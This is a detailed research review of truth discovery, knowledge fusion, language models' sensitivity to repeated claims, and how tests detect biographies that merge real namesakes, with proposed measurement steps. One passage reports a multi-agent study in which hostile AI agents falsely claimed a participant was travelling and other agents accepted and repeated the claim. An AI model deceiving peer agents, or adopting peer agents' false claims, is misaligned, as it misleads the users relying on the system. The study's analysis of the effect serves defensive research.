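The method then reduces the votes of probable copiers. If source 3 gets one vote, a source that certainly copies it gets 0.2, the chance that it provided the value independently, and a second such copier gets 0.04. "BEA" ends up with about 1.24 votes instead of three. This corrects the answers for DeWitt and Halevy, but BEA still has more votes than UC Irvine and AT&T, which have one each. When the method also estimates each source's accuracy, its estimate gradually rises to 0.97 for source 1 and falls to 0.40 for source 3, and it gets all five researchers right.

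The order of the steps matters. If the program counted every copy in the first round, it would accept the copied errors as true, and the copiers would then seem to share only true values.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookstores. For 100 books, they checked the author list the method selected against the book's cover.

| Method | Correct author lists |
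|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Accuracy only | 79% |
| Copying only | 83% |
| Accuracy and copying | 87% |
| Accuracy, copying and similar spellings | 89% |

A hundred books are too few to separate the closest results, but a further check supports the gain over voting. On the 143 books where voting disagreed with the method that accounts for accuracy and copying, the method was right on 119 and voting on 15. Limiting the vote to the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most did not make it reliable, since it was right only 58% of the time.

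Copiers can escape detection by changing enough of what they copy. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, it took about 500 colluding sources to overturn one true value if they copied 80% of their data, but only six if they copied half. A shared error doesn't prove copying, since two unrelated mistakes seem to have produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

### Errors made while reading

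The bookstore test used listings with a clear author field. Software that collects facts from ordinary web pages can also misread a page, so a correct page can appear to support a false claim. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) described a very large collection of such facts built at Google. Programs called extractors turned web pages into short three-part statements, such as "Tom Cruise, date of birth, 3 July 1962".

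*From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (2015), by much the same team, calls the task of estimating which of these statements are true "knowledge fusion". The team ran 12 extractors on more than a billion pages and obtained 1.6 billion different statements covering 43 million entities. They compared the statements with Freebase, a database that people had checked, and estimated that only about 30% were true.

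They then examined 25 false statements, some of which had more than one error. In 44% of them, an extractor had attached information to the wrong entity, for example by treating the Broadway show *Les Misérables* as the novel. Errors in picking out the words that made up the fact also occurred in 44%, and 20% had the wrong relation, such as naming a book's author as its editor. Only 4% repeated a false claim from the page.

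This is one of the few direct counts of false merges in a system that reads the web. If the sample is typical, roughly three in ten of all the statements involved a wrong entity. But with only 11 cases out of 25, false merges could account for anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds of the errors. The 70% error rate is also somewhat too high, because Freebase lacked some true facts. Both figures describe the output of 2013 software before any fusion.

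Fusion removed many errors. Of the statements to which the best version gave a probability above 90%, 94% were true. To see which errors remained, the team examined 20 statements that had a probability of 1 but disagreed with Freebase. Ten of these were acceptable. Eight were real errors that one or two extractors had repeated across many pages, and three of those eight were attached to the wrong entity.

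The same error on many pages works like a copy, even if their writers worked independently. Statements supported by 1,000 combinations of page and extractor (a program that pulls statements from pages) were only 75% accurate. Among statements with the same number of combinations, those found by at least eight extractors were on average 70% more accurate than those found by only one. Even different extractors may not be independent, because many of them used the same component to decide which entity a name referred to.

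*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), also by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, separates errors on a web page from errors made by the programs that extract facts from it. In its example, five extractors read eight pages for Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages give the USA, two give Kenya and two don't mention it. But the extractors make mistakes, so counting each pair of page and extractor as a separate vote gives each country 12 votes.

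Unlike ordinary truth discovery, the method also estimates whether the page contains the claim at all. It starts by assuming that an extractor finds 80% of the claims on a page and has a 20% chance of reporting one that isn't there. Each extractor that reports the claim therefore multiplies the odds that the page contains it by 4, and each one that doesn't divides them by 4. The odds rise by a factor of 1,024 if all five extractors report "Kenya" and fall by a factor of 64 if only one does. The method then estimates which claims are true, how accurate each page is and how reliable each extractor is, and repeats the cycle.

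The team applied this to 2.8 billion statements and scored the accuracy of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. Separating the two kinds of error reduced the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.131 to 0.105. When the team used Freebase to set the starting values, separating them reduced it from 0.063 to 0.054. They also manually checked 100 websites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how other pages link to a site. Fourteen of 15 gossip sites were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

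The method caught many bad extractions. It usually gave a very low probability that a page contained an impossible statement, such as an athlete weighing more than 1,000 pounds. A merge of two people is harder to catch because the resulting statement can be plausible, such as a judge having been born in Tromsø. If five extractors rely on the same component to identify people, they will all make the same merge, and the method will count it as five separate findings. The team also had no way to detect copying among billions of pages.

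### How language models weigh repeated claims

A language model that reads several documents also has to weigh them, but it has no explicit step for estimating their accuracy or finding copies. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights handle conflicting sources. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, product or other entity. The tables differed in one detail, such as a nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers then added a source to each table and measured how much the model's probabilities changed.

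All the models favoured a table with a source over one without. Eleven of the 13 favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, and all of them tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. So models respond to signs of reliability, but these signs were only labels, and the test contained no record of how often a source had been right, which truth discovery uses.

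Repetition could outweigh the labels. The researchers set a government table against a different value from social media, presented in three ways. The figures are the average shifts in the models' preferences for each version, compared with a single social media table.

| Support for the social media value | Average shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 |
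| One table that names both users | 6.2 |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |

The first two versions contain the same evidence, since two users support the value in both. The third contains less, because one user repeating a claim adds no evidence. Yet the repetition influenced the models almost as much as two users with separate tables did, and enough to reverse their preference for the government source. The models were evidently responding more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

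An instruction to consider the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities whether or not a table was repeated, and combining this with a prompt about credibility. In the comparison between a government and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. They point out that deleting the duplicates would also have worked here, but real documents repeat a claim in different words.

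The models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first, so a newer model that compares its documents step by step might do better. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still chose a value most of the time, although nothing in the two tables showed which value was correct.

Repetition can also sustain errors when models exchange messages. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) used a scheduling task in which hostile agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers selected 220 cases where another agent had accepted the claim and asked that agent again. With the full conversation, 58% of the answers were false. Removing the messages their method identified as supporting the claim reduced this to 2%, while removing the same number of messages at random left 41%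 false. Removing only the single most important message left 50% false, because the other repetitions could keep the error going. The cases were chosen because the agents had been fooled, so 58% isn't an estimate of how often this happens.

What a model learned in training acts as another source. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models often kept to a memorised fact when the prompt contradicted it. This helps when the prompt is wrong, for example if it places London in France, but it helps less when the memorised claim comes from hundreds of copies of one mistaken article.

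### Conflicts that are not real

All these methods assume that the conflicting values answer the same question. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* places fusion after the step that decides which records belong together, so any false merge happens before fusion begins.

Suppose a system has filed seven pages under one Anna Brandt. Five are about the judge and give her birthplace as Graz, and two are about the glaciologist and give Tromsø. All seven are correct. With 80% accuracy for each page and 100 possible wrong birthplaces, truth discovery calculates odds of

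400⁵ / 400² = 400³ = 64,000,000 to 1

in favour of Graz. It discards a true statement and is almost certain of the result, even if the user asked about the glaciologist. It then lowers the accuracy of the two pages about her. If they agree on other details of her life, the method treats these as shared errors and concludes that one page probably copied the other. Better fusion makes this worse, since the calculation would be right if there were only one Anna Brandt.

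Prompts can contain the same assumption. In a test on general-knowledge questions, *ConflictScore* (2026) tells the model to "choose the most reliable answer" when documents conflict. That instruction suits questions with a single right answer, but not questions like those in WhoQA, where the right answer differs for each namesake.

One remedy is to decide together which records describe the same entity and which of their values are correct. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2010), in *Record Linkage with Uniqueness Constraints and Erroneous Values*, give an example with ten sources that list Microsoft and a company called Macrosoft. One source has a record for "MS Corp." with Macrosoft's phone number and address. A program that links records before checking their values may join this one to Macrosoft, because two of the three fields agree. But nine other sources list that phone number for Macrosoft,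 and two others list "MS Corp." with Microsoft's details. Guo and colleagues' method uses this evidence while it links the records, so it can treat the phone number as an error and keep the companies apart.

This works because a phone number usually belongs to one business. Thousands of people were born in Graz, so a shared birthplace is weak evidence that two pages are about the same woman. Different birthplaces are much stronger evidence that the pages are about different women, since nobody is born in two places. A system that finds Graz on five reliable pages and Tromsø on two others should therefore check whether the pages describe two women before deciding which page is wrong. *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025) describes this step, deciding whether two records mean the same thing, as a central part of "knowledge fusion".

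### Joining surveys of different people

Statistical matching deliberately combines records from different people. One survey might ask about age and television, and another about age and shopping. An advertiser wants to know what the viewers of a programme buy, but nobody answered both surveys. *Uncertainty analysis in statistical matching* notes that record linkage is impossible here because the samples do not overlap.

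A common solution is to pair each viewer with a shopper of the same age and copy the shopper's answers across. *Data Integration in Causal Inference* (2021) explains that this is valid only under conditional independence. Among people of the same age, what someone watches must be unrelated to what they buy. In symbols, with X for the shared variable and Y and Z for the other two,

P(Y, Z | X) = P(Y | X) × P(Z | X).

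*Statistical matching of non-Gaussian data* (2019) calls the assumption strong and untestable, since no one in the data has both Y and Z recorded. Koo, Lim and Sohn (2026) point out in *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge beyond Conditional Independence* that it also implies the imported variable cannot improve a prediction of Y once X is known. Any link between television and shopping in the joined file therefore comes entirely from age.

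Some conclusions hold without the assumption. Suppose 60% of people have A and 70% have B. Out of 100 people, 60 have A and only 30 lack B, so at least 30 must have both. At most 60 can, because no more than that have A. In general,

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

Assuming independence would give 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, but the data fit any figure from 30% to 60% equally well. These two limits are called the Fréchet bounds.

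A shared variable can narrow the range. Suppose half the people are young, and 90% of them have A and 90% have B. Among the rest, 30% have A and 50% have B, so the overall shares are still 60% and 70%. The share with both A and B is between 80% and 90% for the young and between 0% and 30% for the others, so the overall share is between 40% and 60%. Assuming A and B are independent within each group gives 48%.

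That single figure can be quite wrong. In an example where the real overlap was known, *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) reports that assuming conditional independence gave 21.2%, while the true figure was 28.0%. Other methods replace this assumption with a different one. For example, *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (Kim, Berg and Park, 2015) assumes that one of the shared variables affects Z but has no direct effect on Y. Software can also report the range itself. The statistical matching package *StatMatch 1.4.3* includes functions for the Fréchet bounds.

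A matched file can therefore support statements about how common A and B are in each age group, and bounds on how many people have both. It can't support a statement about any one row, because the person in that row doesn't exist. Unlike the analyst who built the file, a reader of a model's merged biography doesn't know that it combines details from different people.

The same reasoning applies to merged claims, such as the invented finding that evening coffee drinkers have higher blood pressure. One study measured coffee and sleep, and the other measured sleep and blood pressure. Suppose half of all people sleep too little. Among them, 60% drink coffee in the evening and 40% have high blood pressure. Among the others, both figures are 20%. If coffee and blood pressure are independent within each group, 35% of evening coffee drinkers have high blood pressure, compared with about 27% of everyone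 else, so the model's claim appears correct. Without that assumption, the two studies are consistent with any rate from 0% to 75% among evening coffee drinkers. Only a study that measured coffee and blood pressure in the same people could rule out a rate of zero.

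## Which tests can see a merge when every single fact checks out?

Many tests of a model's biographies check one fact at a time, which cannot reveal a merge of two real people. The best-known example is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. If A is the list of short statements, or atomic facts, that a language model extracts from a text y, and C is the knowledge source, the score is

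FS(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ [C supports a], summed over every fact a in A.

Here |A| is the number of facts, and the bracket is 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't.

Chiang and Lee obtained a biography that merged two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and a football figure. It scored 100% because each man's page supported part of it. This case violates an assumption listed in *OpenFActScore* (2025), that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. The same sentence about "Dick Hanley" can be true according to one man's page and false according to the other's.

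*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a related flaw, "reference ambiguity". On its own, a fact such as "he died in 1970" doesn't show who "he" is. SAFE, a 2024 metric that checks facts with Google Search, therefore rewrites each fact to make sense by itself. Rewriting can replace the pronoun with a name, but "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is still true of the football figure. It would expose the merge only if it carried over an identifying detail, as in "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970".

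### One person per biography

Chiang and Lee changed the metric so that facts that seem to describe one person must all fit one person. Their version, D-FActScore, has four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic facts, as before.
2. Group the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same individual.
3. Link each group to the entity whose page supports the most facts in it.
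4. Check every fact in the group against that page only.

If Aᵢ is a group of facts and Cᵢ is the page linked to it, the score is

D-FS(y) = (1/|A|) × Σᵢ Σ [Cᵢ supports a], where the inner sum covers every fact a in Aᵢ.

Suppose a paragraph about Dick Hanley has 20 facts, 12 from the swimmer's page and 8 from the football figure's. Its FActScore is 100%. If the paragraph reads like the life of one man, all 20 facts form one group, the swimmer's page supports the most of them, and the D-FActScore is 60%. If the paragraph clearly introduces a second Dick Hanley, the facts form two groups, each matched to its own page, and the D-FActScore is also 100%. A model can cover several namesakes without losing points if it clearly distinguishes them.

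In one real output, a model began by describing John Hemming, an explorer born in Vancouver, then attributed to him the schooling of a second John Hemming and the Oxford physics degree of a third. The output scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia into a dataset called AmbigBio. Each name belongs to 4.6 people on average, and the five passages given to each model covered about 2.2 of them. Three freelance fact-checkers reviewed 100 biographies from each of three models. Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version of this review, in which GPT-3.5 extracts and groups the facts and ChatGPT checks them. All scores in the table are percentages.

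| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

In the human checkers' scores, Llama was ahead of Tulu on FActScore but behind it on D-FActScore. Llama mostly copied sentences from the passages, so its facts were accurate, but it was worse at separating the people the passages described.

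The gap between the two scores roughly estimates the false-merge rate, because it is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports but the linked person's page does not. For Llama, the gap is 16.4 points. It doesn't directly show how many biographies were merged, since one stray fact widens the gap much less than an even mixture does. But if each merged biography covered two people and the checkers linked it to the one who fitted best, at most half its facts could count toward the gap. A gap of 16.4 points would then mean that at least about a third of Llama's biographies were merged.

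The automatic version ranked the models in the same order but found smaller gaps. Llama's was 8.9 points, and ChatGPT's was 2.4, compared with the 6.2 that human checkers found for ChatGPT. The automatic version counted the apparent individuals well, so most of the shortfall probably came from how it checked the facts. The human results are also uncertain, because two checkers agreed on only 74% of Llama's facts in the small sample they both reviewed.

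Chiang and Lee then ran the automatic version on all 500 names. The gap was 8.6 points for Llama 2 13B and 8.4 for the larger Llama 2 70B, so size hardly helped. Using ambiguous names in the prompt's worked examples hardly helped either.

D-FActScore needs a source already sorted by entity. Wikipedia has a separate page for each person, but on the open web a checker would first have to work out which pages describe the same person, which is record linkage again. Chiang and Lee give the example of matching a doctoral student's LinkedIn page to their publication list. Their linking step also considered only people in the retrieved passages. That suits a model that has to write from those passages, but an answer from parametric knowledge could draw on anyone. If it drew on a namesake with no Wikipedia page, that person's facts would look invented.

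The metric can't detect a false connection between true facts either. Chiang and Lee give the example "Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain." Merged claims, such as a finding assembled from two studies, could pass for the same reason.

These scores are for models from 2023, so they don't show how often current models merge namesakes. Nobody seems to have published D-FActScores for newer models.

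### Checking against the subject's own article

Some newer tests compare every fact with the subject's own article, which is part of what D-FActScore does. *It's All Training* (2026) asked models what they knew about 500 entities from Wikipedia. A grader model then labelled each fact as supported by the entity's article, contradicted by it or inconclusive. If a model said Judge Anna Brandt was born where the glaciologist was, the judge's article would contradict it. If the model credited her with the glaciologist's ice cores, the article would probably not mention them, and the label would be "inconclusive". Both errors lower the score, but the labels don't distinguish them from invented facts.

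*TriQua* (2026) also uses the subjects' Wikipedia articles, and it can keep qualifiers attached to a claim, which might help detect merges of contexts. If "chief executive" and "until 2019" stay in one claim, the checker can detect that the job ended. Splitting them could leave a claim that is true only of the past.

A judge model can detect planted merges well when it has the right reference. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested this on 3,065 statements based on Wikipedia, replacing each value with another entity's value for the same property. The judge accepted only 2.2% of the altered statements, and some of those may have been true by chance. However, the replacement values did not have to come from namesakes, and a judge that also saw a namesake's page might accept more altered statements.

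But a Wikipedia article leaves out many true facts about its subject. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested a small Llama model and five versions of it trained to be more accurate. They first checked claims from about 490 biographies against web search results. When they checked against the subject's Wikipedia article instead, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the versions that wrote long answers.

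Some of those 20 points could be merges, because a web search can return a namesake's page that supports a false claim. But passages from the articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search supported, and many of the rest may be true but missing from the articles. To tell merges from omissions, someone would have to open the web pages and check whom they describe.

The same weakness can affect training. Amatya and colleagues found that the FactGRPO training method rewards a model for any claim that the evidence supports, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies it produced. A reward that counts supported claims one by one would also score the merged Hanley biography as fully accurate, so training with it would not discourage such merges.

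### Giving every entity a number

Hu and colleagues looked for merges in a database instead of in written answers. Their GPTKB 2.0, from August 2026, contains 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million entities, drawn from GPT-5.1. Every entity has a number, a name and a short description. Identifying entities by name alone would have merged about 132,000 of them.

When GPT-5.1 produces a statement such as "Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich", the system has to decide whether it already has an entry for this Munich. It does so in two rounds, with a description written in between:

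1. **Compare the statement with existing entries.** The system retrieves the five entries with the most similar names. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, reads the statement and the entries' descriptions, then chooses a match, "none of the above" or "unsure". If the only entry for Munich describes a city, it should choose "none of the above", because an actor's notable work is not a city.
2. **Write a description.** If nothing matches, GPT-5.1 writes one sentence about the new entity, based on the statement.
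3. **Compare the descriptions.** The system retrieves up to five entries with exactly the same name and the most similar descriptions, and GPT-5-mini compares them with the new one. If none matches, the system creates a new entry.

Comparing descriptions matters most for very common names. The database has 309 entries called "Faculty of Law", so a search by name alone could easily miss the right one.

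Hu and colleagues checked four samples of 100 by hand.

| Decision | What counted as an error | Errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Joined a name to an entry with the same name | They were different entities | 2 |
| Joined a name to an entry with a different name | They were different entities | 9 |
| Kept two entries with the same name apart | They were the same entity | 0 |
| Kept entries with different names apart | One of the 20 entries with the most similar names was a duplicate | 5 |

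The errors in the first two rows are false merges, and dividing them by the number of joins checked gives a false-match rate. Hu and colleagues also report that 94.5% of merges were correct overall, but this figure averages the two samples, so the overall rate would differ if one kind of join were more common. The samples are small, and well-known entities probably dominate them because the system joins names to their entries most often. The rate for obscure namesakes could be higher.

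One of the two same-name errors concerned Eleonora Gonzaga. GPT-5.1 stated that she influenced Guidobaldo II della Rovere, Duke of Urbino. The name referred to his mother, who died in 1550, but the system linked the statement to a later Eleonora Gonzaga, who married Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622. The sentence itself is plausible, and the only error is in the identifying number attached to the name. The judge model that separately checked whether statements were true received a description of the subject but not of the object, so it could have accepted this statement.

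In one of the errors involving different names, the system treated GSettings, a programming interface for storing a program's settings, as another name for dconf, the software that usually saves them. The two often appear together in technical writing, and a system can merge such things even when their names differ.

Hu and colleagues tested whether comparing descriptions was necessary by building a smaller database of 2.3 million statements without that step. Of 100 names that needed a new entry, the system wrongly joined five to existing ones. Of 100 names that belonged to an existing entry, it joined all of them to some entry, but 22 of the entities had duplicate entries elsewhere in the database.

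The duplicates are good evidence that comparing descriptions helps, but the evidence on false merges is weaker. Hu and colleagues suggest that the missing round could have caught the five wrong joins, but as they describe the procedure, that round receives only names that had no match when the system compared the statement, so it can only add joins, not undo them. The five in 100 also isn't directly comparable with the full system's two in 100, because one is a share of names that needed a new entry and the other is a share of same-name joins.

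These figures depend on the search for similar entries, the descriptions, the prompts and GPT-5-mini's decisions, so none of them measures how GPT-5.1 stores knowledge. For example, the system linked Eleonora Gonzaga's name to the wrong entry after GPT-5.1 had produced the statement.

### Asking whether two names mean one person

Chen and Zhang's benchmark of names from the Mongol world, MHER, directly tests the decision to merge. It contains 396 pairs of names for 84 historical people, written in various languages and scripts. Half of the pairs refer to one person and half to two. The models can answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous". The table shows their answers to the 316 test pairs when they saw only the names. Its numbers are calculated from the percentages Chen and Zhang report.

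| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 111 | 201 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 297 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 303 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53 | 263 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 212 | 0 | 104 |

Ordinary accuracy counts a declined pair as an error. By that measure Qwen3-8B ranks first at 67%, where guessing would score 50%, even though it made 104 wrong decisions and the other four models made four in total. A test of false merges therefore has to count declined pairs separately from wrong decisions.

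The five pairs of different people with identically spelled names show the same problem. The models got none of their 25 answers right from the names alone, but at most nine of those answers were false merges. Luna, Sol and Gemini made no wrong decisions in the test, so each must have declined all five pairs. Qwen never declined, so all five of its answers were false merges. Terra made only four wrong decisions in the whole test, so it must have declined at least one of the five pairs.

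Chen and Zhang also supplied evidence from historical sources for 160 of the pairs, including 108 test pairs. Their first version reused one description whenever the same person appeared, so a model could answer "same" just by noticing repeated text. They discarded that version and required separate evidence for each name. Anyone who builds a test of merges from a database with one description per person could make the same mistake.

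With the new evidence but no names, Qwen judged 94% of the 108 test pairs correctly. Adding the names reduced this to 88%. In four of its 13 false merges, its explanation mentioned conflicting details, such as different dates or family lines, but it still favoured "same". Adding the names raised Qwen's average probability for the right answer from 0.73 to 0.79. But a measure that penalises confident errors more heavily worsened from 0.164 to 0.202, because Qwen gave fairly high probabilities to some of its false merges.

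The larger models got nearly perfect results, but on short, relevant evidence that researchers had selected. Evidence in real archives is often sparser or contradictory. The correct answers come from a curated register, and historians did not label the pairs independently.

### Telling confusion from invention

The 2026 factuality tests described here don't score confusion with a namesake separately from invention, though they come close. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses one prompt for contradictions, which include a wrong entity or identity, and another for fabrications, which include an invented person or event. But wrong dates, numbers and places also count as contradictions, so the result doesn't show how many errors involve namesakes.

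Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other entities. Each prompt gave the name and a short description, such as the person's job and field. A judge model, instructed to watch for people with the same name, decided whether each answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that the description did not reveal. An entity's NameRank score is the share of models that pass.

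A biography of the wrong person scores zero on NameRank, but so does a refusal or an invented biography. An answer with one correct fact and several from a namesake might pass. Li and Shi released the models' answers, so other researchers could count wrong-person biographies separately.

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for his own biography and checked the answers himself. Thirteen models made no errors. He sorted the others' errors into personal details, affiliations, academic history and research. These categories describe what each error was about, not where it came from. He chose himself partly because he knows of nobody else with his name, which rules out confusion with a namesake.

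Monperrus's results may still include merges of people with different names. One model credited him with RepairThemAll, a real tool his former students built without him. He lists this error alongside invented tools, but the information may have come from text about the students.

A checker could sometimes tell whether a model confused two people or invented a fact by looking for someone the wrong fact is true of. *Beyond Questions* gives two examples of wrong birth dates. One model gave Mikhail Pashnin's as 11 May 1986 instead of 11 May 1989, which looks like a slip in the year. Another gave Jerome Messam's as 20 February 1984 instead of 2 April 1985. The day, month and year are all wrong, so it would be worth checking whether that date belongs to someone with a similar name.

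| Test | What it can detect | What it misses or cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Facts that no page supports | Merges in which every fact is true of somebody with that name |
| D-FActScore | Facts about several namesakes in what reads like one biography | Merges with people missing from the source; false connections between true facts |
| Check against the subject's article | Facts that the article contradicts or doesn't support | Whether an unsupported fact is a namesake's, invented, or true but missing from the article |
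| Hand checks of GPTKB 2.0 | Different entities joined under one number | Merges in the model's own answers |
| MHER | A wrong decision that two names mean one person | Merges in ordinary answers, where nobody has asked whether the names match |
| Separate prompts for contradiction and fabrication | A wrong entity, as distinct from an invented one | Whether the wrong entity is a namesake |
| NameRank | Failure to give any specific fact about the right entity | Whether the model confused, invented or declined; mixed answers that contain one correct fact |
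| MonperrusBench | Other people's work credited to the subject | Merges of namesakes, because the subject has none |

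## How could these statistics be used to measure false merges in a model?

When a model answers from memory, researchers usually can't see which of its attributions rest on information about the wrong person. They could adapt the method of Robach and colleagues, who added artificial records to files, by asking the model about invented people who share a name with a real person. Any fact about the real person in the answer would then be misattributed.

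A full measurement could have seven steps. Researchers have tried some on models and others only in record linkage, but nobody seems to have combined them.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Count single attributes given to one intended person | Tried on models |
| 2. Sample names by number of bearers and by the gap in fame | Tried on models for fame alone |
| 3. Ask about invented namesakes of real people | Tried only in record linkage, with artificial records |
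| 4. Check a sample by hand and give an interval | Tried on models, usually without the interval |
| 5. Change one distinguishing detail | Tried on models in other tasks, but not on namesakes |
| 6. Fit a curve from a match score to the probability of a merge | Tried only in record linkage |
| 7. Report refusals and false splits | Tried on models, in separate studies |

### What to count

The unit of measurement is one attribute that the model gives to one intended person. If a user asks where the glaciologist Anna Brandt was born and the model answers "Graz", that is one attribution. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used questions of this kind, such as which instrument a person plays, and told the models to answer with a single short phrase. For longer answers, a checker first has to split the text into single facts, as in D-FActScore.

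Each question needs a description that fits only one person, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the model described the wrong one. It should also ask about an attribute that differs between the namesakes. If both namesakes studied in Vienna, the answer "Vienna" doesn't show whose education the answer refers to. One confusion can put ten wrong facts into a biography, so researchers should count the people affected as well as the errors.

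### Choosing the names

The sample should include names shared by two people and names shared by many, and pairs of people who are about equally famous and pairs who are not. *Beyond Questions* measured fame by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, a public database. It sampled 200 entities from each of three bands: fewer than 20 statements, 20 to 49, and 50 or more. A simple random sample would have included few famous entities, because 62% of the entities were in the lowest band and only 5% in the highest.

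How often the training text mentions someone might be a better measure. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' judgments of popularity followed these counts more closely than Wikipedia popularity. But the method counts only names that refer to a single entity, which rules out shared names such as "Anna Brandt". To tell namesakes apart, researchers would have to count passages where the name occurs with a word such as "judge" or "glaciologist".

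A test for false merges should allow for the obscure person displacing the famous one, as well as the reverse. Zhang and colleagues compared the errors of the open model OLMo with its published training text and found that common facts tended to displace rare ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* found the opposite. Models choosing which of two scientists fitted a description made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, perhaps because the models had learned enough about that person to rule them out.

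An evenly spread sample also has to be weighted to estimate the false-merge rate in ordinary use. Suppose the rate is 2% for names with a small gap in fame and 15% for names with a large one. A sample split evenly between the two groups would give a rate of 8.5%. If nine in ten real questions concern names with a small gap, the rate that users see is 3.3%.

### Asking about invented namesakes

Tests with invented entities are common, but they mostly avoid real names. *HalluLens* (2025) mixes the names of real animals, plants and medicines to make new ones, such as "Penapis lusitanica", and counts how often a model describes them as if they existed. The instructions for *MemoReason* (2026) forbid ordinary first names and surnames. These choices make sense for testing whether a model makes things up, but they leave no real person for the model to confuse with the invented one.

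Lu and colleagues came closer by accident. They searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for the subjects of their 3,000 questions and found no match for 2,995. One of the unmatched subjects was called Emily Brown, a name many real people must have. A search like this can show that no well-documented person has the name, but not that the model has never read about someone with that name.

To test for false merges, researchers could pick a real, documented person and invent a namesake. If the real person were a judge named Anna Brandt, they might ask the model, "Anna Brandt is a beekeeper in Linz who was born in 1958. Which university did she attend?" They would first check that no such beekeeper exists, so the right response would be to decline to answer. If the model names the judge's university, it has attributed the judge's education to the beekeeper.

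Suppose the model gives the real person's attribute in 30 of 500 such questions, a leak rate of 6%. The researchers then ask 2,000 questions about real but obscure people who have a better-known namesake. At the same rate, 2,000 × 0.06 = 120 of the answers should contain the namesake's attribute. If the model declined 1,200 of these questions and gave an attribute in the other 800, the estimated false-merge rate is

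(30 × 2,000/500) / 800 = 120/800 = 15%.

This is Robach and colleagues' formula, with questions in place of records. They also tried linking two artificial files, but one of the programs made as many links between them as between the two real files, so its links could not be used to estimate how many of the real files' links were false. A test of a model should likewise keep one of the two namesakes real.

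A model has no fixed set of pairs to estimate a rate for, but the calculation doesn't need one because it uses two sets of questions that the researchers chose. The result applies to questions like those, just as a survey's results apply to the population it sampled, so a different mix of names would give a different rate.

Some apparent leaks will be lucky guesses. In the study by Lu and colleagues, a model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States. That guess would have looked like a leak if a real Tedoso Hall existed in Ohio. Guesses also favour well-known things. According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer. A model that knows nothing about a person might therefore guess a large university that the real namesake happened to attend.

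To measure this, the researchers could ask the 500 questions again with the same descriptions but names that no documented person has. If 5 of the answers still match the real person's attribute, probably only 25 of the 30 leaks are due to the shared name. The leak rate then falls to 5%, the predicted number of leaks to 100 and the false-merge rate to 12.5%.

### Do invented and real people leak alike?

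The 15% depends on the assumption that questions about invented people leak as often as questions about real obscure ones. They could leak less, because a model may detect that a beekeeper in Linz is missing from its training data and decline to answer. They could also leak more, because a model has no correct facts about an invented person to give instead of the judge's, whereas its training data includes a few about a real glaciologist.

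The best evidence comes from *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which recombined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 invented ones and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, refusal rates for invented concepts correlated strongly with refusal rates for rare real concepts (0.78) and weakly with those for common ones (0.31).

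This is encouraging, but a correlation shows only that the two rates rise and fall together, so a model could still decline 20 points more often for one group than for the other. The benchmark also contains hardly any people, because Jung and Gonen removed personal names from one of their sources.

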